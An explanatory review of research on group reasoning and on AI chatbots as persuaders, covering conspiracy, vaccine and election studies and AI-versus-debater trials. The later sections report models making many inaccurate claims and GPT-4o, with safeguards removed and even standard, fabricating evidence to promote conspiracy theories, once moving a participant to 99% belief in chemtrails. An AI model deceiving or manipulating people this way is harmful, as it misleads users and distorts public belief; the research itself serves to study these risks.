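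The best way to combine such reports is to multiply the odds. Suppose one student is 76% sure that the coin is biased, and the other two are each 51% sure that it is fair. The first student's odds are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. Dividing twice by the others' odds of 0.51/0.49 leaves about 2.9 to 1, or a 75% chance that the coin is biased, so the group should side with the confident student. The real groups were about as accurate as this method and more accurate than simple majority voting, although they weighted their members somewhat too equally.

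Confidence is a useful guide in the disc task because people who do it usually have a good sense of how likely they are to be right. It is a much poorer guide in the bat-and-ball problem, where people who wrongly answer "10 cents" are nearly as confident as those who correctly answer "5 cents". If a speaker sounded equally sure of everything, listeners couldn't use that confidence to tell which claims were more likely to be right.

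### Talking compared with seeing other people's answers

Groups might also do better because members think again when they see that others disagree with them. To test this, Claidière and colleagues divided 226 first-year students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students sat in rows and spent five minutes alone on the bat-and-ball problem or the Paul and Linda problem, writing down an answer every minute. Then students in six groups could talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak. Every group did both problems.

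Seeing each other's answers did not make students improve faster on either problem. When students could talk, the right answer spread quickly from neighbour to neighbour, even when only 2 students in a group of 14 or 3 in a group of 24 had it at first. One group had no correct member when the discussion began, and it still had none at the end.

A later reanalysis, *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021), reports that a majority supported the correct answer in only 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all of them afterwards. Only six groups talked, so the figure of 12 presumably counts each group once per problem. "All" also conflicts with the group that stayed at zero, but the change is large even with one or two exceptions.

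Claidière and colleagues tested online whether a majority could persuade people without arguments. They told participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had given a particular answer to the Paul and Linda problem. Nobody who started with the usual wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the majority supported it. When the researchers added an argument for each answer, 62% switched if the majority was right and 47% if it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

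Authority was more effective than a majority, but its effect barely spread beyond the people the researchers told directly. When the researchers gave the correct answer without explaining it, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they also explained it. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an explanation, only 7 could justify it properly. None of them told the next person that the answer came from the experimenters, and their own weak reasons persuaded almost nobody.

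A person who understands an argument can pass it on. In another experiment, 423 people took part in chains of eight rounds, in which each person read an argument written by someone in the round before. From the second round on, the writers were people who had started with the wrong answer. The arguments were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning, apparently because people rebuilt them from their own understanding instead of memorising them. Incomplete arguments changed fewer people's minds (22%, against 50% for complete ones), but 18 of the 26 people they persuaded went on to write a complete argument.

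Claidière and colleagues built a simple model of how far an answer could spread in this way. In each generation, 10% of people solve the problem alone. The others each read one argument, chosen at random from the previous generation. If it is correct, then with probability *T* they understand it and can pass it on. The share of people with a correct argument, *p*, therefore settles where *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*Tp*, or *p* = 0.1/(1 − 0.9*T*). Only 18% of people end up with a correct argument if *T* is 50%, and only 53% do even if *T* is 90%. But if people read three arguments each, about half end up with a correct one when *T* is 50%, because most of them read at least one good argument.

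In the model, wrong arguments never change the mind of someone who is right. This assumption is reasonable for these puzzles, but false arguments could spread in the same way on a subject where they also persuade people.

People can also learn from each other without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced face-to-face discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions. People learned as much as they did in ordinary groups, and the learning carried over to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. In Lyon, the silent students could see different answers but received no feedback on which were right.

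### Larger crowds and questions of fact

Four or five people can easily hold one conversation, but a hundred cannot. Talking might also destroy the advantage that large groups get from independent judgments. When many people guess a number independently, their errors partly cancel out, so the average guess is often much better than a typical one. Voting has a similar benefit if people decide independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. If people influence each other, they may all make the same mistake.

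Mercier and Claidière tested whether discussion helps or harms large groups with 1,958 visitors to a science fair in 11 French towns. They formed 33 groups of about 20 to more than 200 people and gave each group one problem. People first worked alone for five minutes and then talked with their immediate neighbours.

Two of the problems were demonstrative. After discussion, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Paul and Linda problem, and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a baguette and a sweet. In every group that worked on Paul and Linda, at most 17% of members had the right answer before discussion and at least 75% had it afterwards. Across both problems, a majority had the right answer in 2 of 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards. This experiment had no silent groups for comparison, so extra thinking time may have contributed,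 but the Lyon experiment suggests that it was not the main cause.

For the two factual problems, participants estimated how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building (73) and how many goals players scored at the 2010 football World Cup (145). The researchers measured both how far off each person was and how far off each group's average was. These two errors can change separately. If one person guesses 95 goals and another guesses 205, they are off by 50 and 60, but their average of 150 is off by only 5. If they talk and both settle on 150, each is much closer to the correct answer, but the average has not changed.

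On the World Cup question, the typical error fell from 96 goals to 52 after discussion, but the groups' averages were no more accurate overall, with two groups improving and two getting worse. On the question about lifts, most people had guessed too low, and discussion moved the guesses up. The typical error fell only from 55 to 48, but the average improved in all six groups.

In nine of the ten groups, people moved further towards the correct number than they would have by simply compromising on their group's starting average. Mercier and Claidière think that arguments caused this. For example, someone who knows that a World Cup has 64 matches can point out that 400 goals would mean more than six per match. But the answer sheets don't show whether people followed reasoning like this or just trusted a neighbour who knew about football.

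Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, describe a similar result from an earlier study by Sniezek and Henry, in which people estimated how common various causes of death were in the United States. Groups of three made more accurate estimates than individuals, and groups with more varied initial opinions did best. Nearly a third of the groups did better than their best member. They could not have done this just by picking out the most knowledgeable member, so people must have combined what they knew. Mercier and Landemore acknowledge, however, that when people have different information, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from arguments and how much from the facts themselves.

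### Children, other cultures and low expectations

If reasoning evolved for argument, discussion should help people everywhere, children as well as adults. In his review *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children*, Mercier argues that children have at least basic skills of argument and benefit from reasoning together.

Trouche and colleagues tested 151 French schoolchildren, mostly aged 10 or 11, on three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. The children worked alone, then discussed two of the problems in groups of four or five.

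| Problem | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Groups that adopted a correct member's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines making objects | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Problem from a mathematics textbook | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp collector's profit | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

In 12 cases on the first two problems, the children with the right answer did not include the group's single most confident member, and the group still got the right answer in 11 of them. Children whose groups included someone with the right answer also did about as well on later versions of the problems as children who had heard an adult explain the solution, so they seem to have learned as much from a classmate's argument.

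The results were different for the stamp problem, which is based on an old puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He pays $140 and receives $160, so he makes $20, but many people say $10. Children with the right answer could explain it just as clearly, yet they lost the discussion in 5 groups out of 13, and confidence predicted the result about as well as correctness did. Johnson and Torcivia had found much the same with pairs of adults in 1967. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some people find it difficult to contradict a confident person who gives the tempting wrong answer. If so, being able to demonstrate the right answer is not always enough to persuade a group, even when the arithmetic is easy.

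*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports that in one Japanese experiment, the success rate on the selection task rose from 20% for people working alone to 63% in groups. This result is notable because some psychologists have claimed that East Asian cultures discourage open disagreement. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues) found a similar improvement in two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala. These results make it unlikely that the benefits of discussion depend on Western culture or schooling. The evidence on very young children is narrower, since most of it comes from better-off Western families, in which parents tend to talk to their children a lot (Mercier et al., 2017).

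In six studies, Mercier and colleagues asked people to solve the selection task and to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on it. They tested Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much discussion would help, even after hearing the correct answer explained or after solving the problem in a group themselves. People who expect little from discussion may not seek it out.

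### When discussion helps

Discussion is most likely to lead a group to the right answer when its members disagree and want to be right. They also need to know enough to recognise a good argument, and whoever has one must speak up. In a later chapter on argument as collaborative reasoning, Moshman writes that groups can also be less rational than their members, and that much depends on whether people respect both reasons and each other.

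Mercier and Landemore describe deliberation as an exchange in which one person gives an argument for an opinion, a second person with a different opinion examines it and replies, and the first then examines the reply. Someone who listens only to prepare a rebuttal is not deliberating in their sense, because the argument has no real chance of changing that person's mind. This description is useful, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a discussion goes badly, the theory's defenders can always say that the participants weren't really evaluating each other's arguments, so researchers need to check independently whether they were.

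As the theory predicts, people who already agree often finish a discussion with more extreme views than they had at the start. Psychologists call this group polarisation.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without any dishonesty or bad logic. Five people each know two reasons for a policy that none of the others know, and all five know the same single reason against it. If they began undecided and each reason changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, each person is 60% confident that the policy is good. After they share their reasons, each has ten in favour and one against. Someone who treats these as a fair sample will be 97% confident. But people outside the group may know ten other reasons against the policy. The members have made the same mistake as someone who treats the evidence a speaker has selected as a fair sample, although here nobody selected the evidence on purpose.

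Groups can also miss the flaw in an argument when all their members believe its conclusion, since nobody has much reason to look for it. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentine students to judge, either alone or in groups, whether each of eight short arguments was logically valid. One argument was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act. Groups did slightly better overall, averaging 6.1 correct answers compared with 5.7 for individuals. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups averaged 1.0 correct answers and individuals 1.2.

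Sometimes people agree only because the relevant facts are scattered among them. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same three good points about Ben. Each also knows two good points about Anna that the others don't. They all prefer Ben, by three points to two, although Anna has six good points in all. Psychologists call this a "hidden profile". Garold Stasser and William Titus began experiments on the problem in 1985, and researchers have since found that groups often choose the wrong option because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows. Skill at judging arguments helps little here, because people who already agree on Ben see no reason to argue.

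Disagreement may not be enough if the subject is politically charged. Massolo and Traversi gave 111 Argentine students eight arguments about abortion, again asking only whether the conclusions followed logically. The students worked alone and then in groups. Accuracy rose from 67% to 77%, but the groups' answers fitted a majority rule better than "truth wins". Massolo and Traversi suggest that students may have been defending their side of the abortion debate instead of discussing logic.

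That may be so, but the evidence is weak. On 17 occasions only one member of a group started with the right answer, and the group chose that answer 7 times (41%). In a parallel experiment with uncontroversial arguments, lone correct members prevailed only 27% of the time, yet Massolo and Traversi concluded that "truth wins" fit those results. Each question also had just two possible answers, so many of these people may have been guessing and had no argument to give. Because 92% of the students were on the same side of the abortion debate, few groups had a real political disagreement. The safest conclusion is that a lone correct person often loses when the logic is hard to explain, whatever the subject.

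A group can also go wrong because its members respond to the best arguments they have. In 1993, Levin and Druyan had groups of children discuss a difficult problem about motion, and the groups gave more wrong answers after the discussion than before. To solve the problem, the children needed to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, the rate at which something turns. When a wheel spins, every point on it has the same angular speed, but a point on the rim travels faster than one near the centre. Trouche and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, suspect that children who didn't know the distinction had better reasons for the wrong answer than for the right one. If so, the children moved towards the wrong answer even though they were using their judgement properly. The same can happen to adults when a subject depends on ideas they have never learned.

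Ethical questions raise a further difficulty, because people may disagree about what makes an answer right. At the science fair, Mercier and Claidière asked some groups how much compensation a worker should get for losing a little finger in an accident, and others how much a diner should get for finding earthworms in a restaurant meal. They expected discussion to have no systematic effect, as is typical in small groups. About a quarter of the answers didn't fit any of their main categories, and they drew no firm conclusion from the rest. They could count how many people changed their answers, but they had no correct sum to compare the answers with, so even if everyone had agreed on a figure, that would not have shown it was fairer than the figures people started with.

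## Trials of AI systems as persuaders

Mercier argues that people resist written arguments mainly because nobody answers their objections. If he is right, a chatbot that answers those objections should persuade well, and it should do so through its reasons, not because people trust or like it. Mercier was among the first to test this, using chatbots much simpler than today's.

### Chatbots with prewritten answers

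Many people distrust genetically modified food, although scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), who included Mercier, compared several ways of making attitudes towards it more favourable. Pointing out the scientific consensus had some effect. Good rebuttals of the most common objections had a much larger effect, and the people most hostile at the start changed most, though they also had the most room to change. Some participants saw all the rebuttals at once, while others used a chatbot to pick the objections that concerned them. The researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

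In *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact* (2021), Altay, Mercier and two colleagues also tested a chatbot about Covid-19 vaccines on 701 French people. Users chose from a set of questions rather than typing their own, and vaccine specialists had approved the answers. After a few minutes, the share of users who did not intend to get vaccinated had fallen from 36% to 29%, while the share in a comparison group had barely changed. But the comparison group had read only about 90 words from a government website, so the chatbot's users had received far more information as well as a choice of what to read.

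Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, tested whether dialogues are more persuasive when readers choose them. They recruited 716 people in Britain who had earlier said they were against the vaccines or neutral, and gave each four short dialogues adapted from the French chatbot. Half chose their dialogues and half got a random selection. The share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44% overall, and choosing made no difference. Everyone read dialogues, so part of the fall may reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

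These results fit the idea that reasons persuade people, but give little support to the idea that people need a conversation to be persuaded. A defender of the argumentative theory can reply that a list of rebuttals also answers objections, if its writer guessed them correctly. The common objections to vaccines and genetically modified food are well known, but it is much harder to guess why a particular person believes that the government staged the moon landings.

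### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A large language model then argued against their particular reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reports that belief fell substantially and was still lower two months later. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects.

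The result supports Mercier's view that people respond to arguments that address their objections. But Mercier and others have also suggested that people hold conspiracy beliefs for social reasons, or to justify what they want to do anyway, and not because they are trying to work out what is true. If that were the whole explanation, counterevidence should have had little effect.

The conversations might have worked for reasons other than their arguments. The model was polite, wrote at length, and appeared neutral. To find out what mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature at a time. Participants rated their confidence in their chosen theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. They began at about 82 on average in the first experiment, which had these results:

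| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | 0.54 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.57 |
| Model told to be brief | 13.8 | 0.65 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 | 0.59 |
| Researchers disclosed that the model would try to persuade | 9.1 | 0.46 |
| Participants rated a belief statement that left out their own evidence | 13.3 | 0.66 |
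| Participants rated their belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 | 0.52 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 0.22 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard conversation. In that version the model still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It might ask someone who thought the 9/11 attacks were an inside job to think about the victims and first responders. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

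The comparison is also evidence against Maynard's suggestion that people might believe a model because it seems helpful and patient. According to ratings of the first messages, the model built as much rapport without facts as in the standard conversation, but it lost most of its effect. When the researchers told it to be brief, it dropped much of the rapport and kept the evidence, and belief fell at least as far as in the standard conversation. The comparison doesn't test whether fluency matters, because every version was fluent.

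The experiment could have missed smaller influences, because it was likely to detect a difference from the standard conversation only if that difference was at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Disclosing the model's aim, for example, might have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it slightly.

The second experiment used a newer model and tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after the conversation, compared with 17% after the single message and 1.5% after the unrelated chat.

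The model wrote the single message in reply to what the participant had said, so it was not quite like a leaflet. For example, someone who thinks the American flag on the moon should have hung limp can learn that a rod along the top edge held it out. As with the list of rebuttals about modified food, answering a person's actual reasons seems to matter more than continuing the exchange.

### Political persuasion and the number of claims

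In the conspiracy experiments, the model argued for conclusions supported by strong evidence, but political issues rarely have a side that is so clearly right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

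The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to present facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the simple instruction: reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which involves drawing out the listener's own experiences. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

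So far, this is much what the argumentative theory would predict. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in the conversations and found that models were more persuasive when they made more of them. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, so something that varied with it may be partly responsible for the association.

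The extra claims were often less accurate. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

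A training method also made models less accurate, but by a smaller amount. At each turn, a model produced at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade the listener most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under those settings, models made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

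False claims do not seem to be what made these models persuasive. Rand, who also worked on this research, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts will eventually run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, after allowing for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims helped more than accurate ones.

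In these experiments, conversation did have a clear advantage over a written message. A 200-word message moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. This seems to conflict with the results for vaccines and modified food, and with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. One possible explanation is that a conversation can contain much more information than a 200-word message. In the experiments where interaction added little, people who read a message instead could often get a comparable amount of information.

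Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. Each chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates with voters who knew they were talking to an AI. The studies included more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers. In Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed a candidate moved by about 10 points.

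When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. This closely resembles the result for conspiracy theories, although the participants were different. The chatbots' factual claims were again not always correct, and in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate further to the right.

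The same kind of system could therefore move Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, so the direction in which a person's opinion moved depended on which chatbot the researchers had assigned. This does not prove that either group was reasoning badly. People usually know more points in favour of their own candidate, so a voter who hears several new and relevant facts about the opponent should probably become a little less hostile. But if only one side in an election could use such a system, voters would learn the facts that suited that side.

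People may change their views more on subjects they have thought about less. The largest shift came when about 500 people talked to chatbots about a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American. Views of presidential candidates are harder to change, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

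People can also present facts when they argue about politics, so these results leave open whether AI has any special advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with expert humans in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. They told the models to argue with facts and evidence, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

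| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could earn bonuses for doing well. AI was more persuasive on all ten issues. Among participants who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of people. No individual human persuader clearly outperformed AI.

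The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. They became about one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed. In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

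The AI's advantage was that it could say much more in the time available. The restricted AI was just as fluent as before but no more persuasive than a good debater. It also took more exchanges to reach the same result, averaging 6.4 against the coached debaters' 4.7, so its individual messages were probably no better than theirs. The experiment may exaggerate the AI's advantage somewhat, because participants could not paste in prepared text and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply.

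*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It reports that a model outdid paid human persuaders in an online quiz, possibly because the model expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. Their models used fewer emphatic words than people did, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI's lead.

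In their last experiment, the researchers measured donations of real money. Participants talked to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The model had been told to explain what individual donations achieve, so here too it was persuading with information. But participants also rated the AI higher on every other technique the researchers asked about, including ones it had not been told to use. People who have just been persuaded may look back favourably on the whole conversation, so their ratings are a poor guide to what persuaded them.

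Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Four to five months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

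An earlier summary of the research found effectively no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour.

Differences in the models and formats tested can partly reconcile the two findings. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and the newest model in their data was Claude 3.7. Five of the 12 comparisons used the much older GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write a single message of under 200 words. A model limited to one short message cannot benefit from its speed, and the later experiment also produced a tie once the researchers removed that advantage. The single-message format cannot be the full explanation, because another five comparisons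 involved conversations. The individual results also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or setting.

### Whether people defer to AI

Another possibility is that people believe a chatbot because they regard AI as knowledgeable and impartial. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the researchers told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI. Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the conversations but led some participants to think they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues report that belief fell by a comparable amount. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* assigned 554 people to a chatbot labelled as human, a chatbot labelled as AI, or a control group, and concluded that the conversations worked despite the AI label, not because of it.

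Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants, who had rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of trust was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. But even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by about 11 points more than in the control group. This fits Mercier and Sperber's claim that an argument can persuade someone who has no special reason to trust the speaker.

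The comparison with a human expert shows that people can be persuaded without thinking the source is an AI, but they may still need to think it is well informed. When a participant reads that the steel in the Twin Towers reached a certain temperature, the argument depends on that figure being right, and hardly anyone can check it during the conversation. People may follow the argument but take its facts on trust, whether they think the facts come from a machine or an expert.

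Deference may matter more on moral questions, where there may be no fact to check. Landes, Francis and Everett concluded in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that people give weight to an AI's recommendations, within limits. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can change people's moral positions. If someone adopts a moral view because an AI model recommended it, rather than because of the reasons the model gave, the argumentative theory does not explain the change.

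### Good reasons or many reasons

These trials may show that people respond to good reasons, or only that they respond to text that looks full of reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. Removing the facts made the messages less persuasive, both about conspiracy theories and in elections, but both explanations predict this, because a message without facts neither contains good evidence nor appears to. Most participants who changed their minds about conspiracy theories said that the model's facts and logic had persuaded them, but they would probably say the same if the sheer number of facts and arguments had impressed them.

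The findings on the number of claims give more support to the second reading. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

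Even a careful listener might find longer messages more persuasive. Suppose a person would change their mind only if someone answered one particular worry, and each claim has a 5% chance of answering it. Twelve claims have a 46% chance of including an answer (1 − 0.95^12), and 37 claims have an 85% chance. This person responds only to what is relevant, yet the model is still more likely to persuade them if it writes more. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility and two others: each claim may add a little, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Their data cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

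The conspiracy experiments suggest that persuasion does not depend only on the number of claims. The model made about 18 claims per conversation in the brief version, compared with 26 in the standard one. If each claim had changed belief by 0.3 points, as in the British political experiments, the brief version should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less. Instead it reduced belief slightly more, and the plausible range of results excludes a shortfall of more than about 1.5 points. The comparison is rough because the topics and the measures of opinion were different, but it suggests that a few claims that answer a person's own reasons can persuade as much as many general ones.

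Costello and colleagues also found that people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence changed their minds more than others did. One would expect this if the conversations worked by giving people good evidence, but the same willingness could also make these people easier to mislead with selective evidence. The researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

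Speed could matter too. Edwards and Smith found that people take longer over arguments they disagree with because they are searching their memories for objections. Someone who receives nearly 300 words covering several points at once may not manage to do this for each one. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this explanation and noted that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders. It kept 14% of its original size and theirs 5%, though both figures are very uncertain.

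A listener has to judge both whether the stated facts are true and whether they support the conclusion. These trials provide fairly clear evidence about the first judgement. People accepted many claims that they could not check, from a source they knew nothing about, and did not notice which were false. Mercier's account implies that an unfamiliar source should have little influence in such a case, so on this point the results are closer to what Maynard expects. In Mercier's defence, most of the claims were true, and people who believe an apparently knowledgeable stranger will usually be right if the stranger is right four times out of five. But believing an AI system in this way works only as long as those who run the models keep them accurate.

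The trials provide much less evidence about whether people could tell if the facts supported the conclusion. Testing this would require keeping the number of claims the same while varying their relevance, for example by replacing half of the relevant facts with true but irrelevant ones. None of the trials did this. The University of Nijmegen experiment on the oral exam, which did not use AI, came close to such a test, and its readers hardly noticed the weaker evidence.

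## Trials comparing arguments for true and false conclusions

In most trials so far, a chatbot argued for true conclusions, or for political positions that were neither clearly true nor clearly false. A few researchers have had the same chatbot argue for true conclusions in some conversations and false ones in others.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared arguments for true and false conclusions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

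### Why participants should start out unsure

The earlier experiments on conspiracy theories recruited believers, whose confidence averaged about 82 out of 100 in one experiment. Believers can't provide a fair comparison, because they have more room to move down than up. Suppose someone is 82% confident in a theory and hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their confidence should rise by 11 points, to 93%, if the argument supports the theory, but fall by 22 points, to 60%, if it counts against the theory. The second argument seems to have twice the effect, although both are equally strong. For someone who starts at 50%, either argument should change confidence by 25 points.

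Costello and colleagues asked participants for a theory they were unsure about. If a chatbot had instead debunked theories to believers and promoted them to sceptics, the many other differences between the two groups might have affected the result. The researchers had an AI model check that each description sounded undecided, and kept only people whose confidence was between 25 and 75. Average confidence in the first experiment was 55.

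Testing undecided people makes the comparison fair, but they may know too little to notice a false claim. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a truth advantage, meaning that arguments for true conclusions are more persuasive, only among people who were confident to begin with. Experiments on undecided people could miss such an advantage.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

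In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief fell by an average of 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for one. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but any advantage from arguing for the truth is very unlikely to have been more than about one point.

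The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and its effects in the two directions were again similar.

One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for this with fabricated evidence, and by the end the participant was 99% confident and saying that people needed to stand up to those in power. The researchers then had a second chatbot correct the false claims, including by explaining that the trails are condensation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. Few people's confidence changed this much, but the case shows that an undecided person may know little that counters invented evidence.

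An AI model with web access also rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. The table gives the main results of the first three experiments. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
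| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

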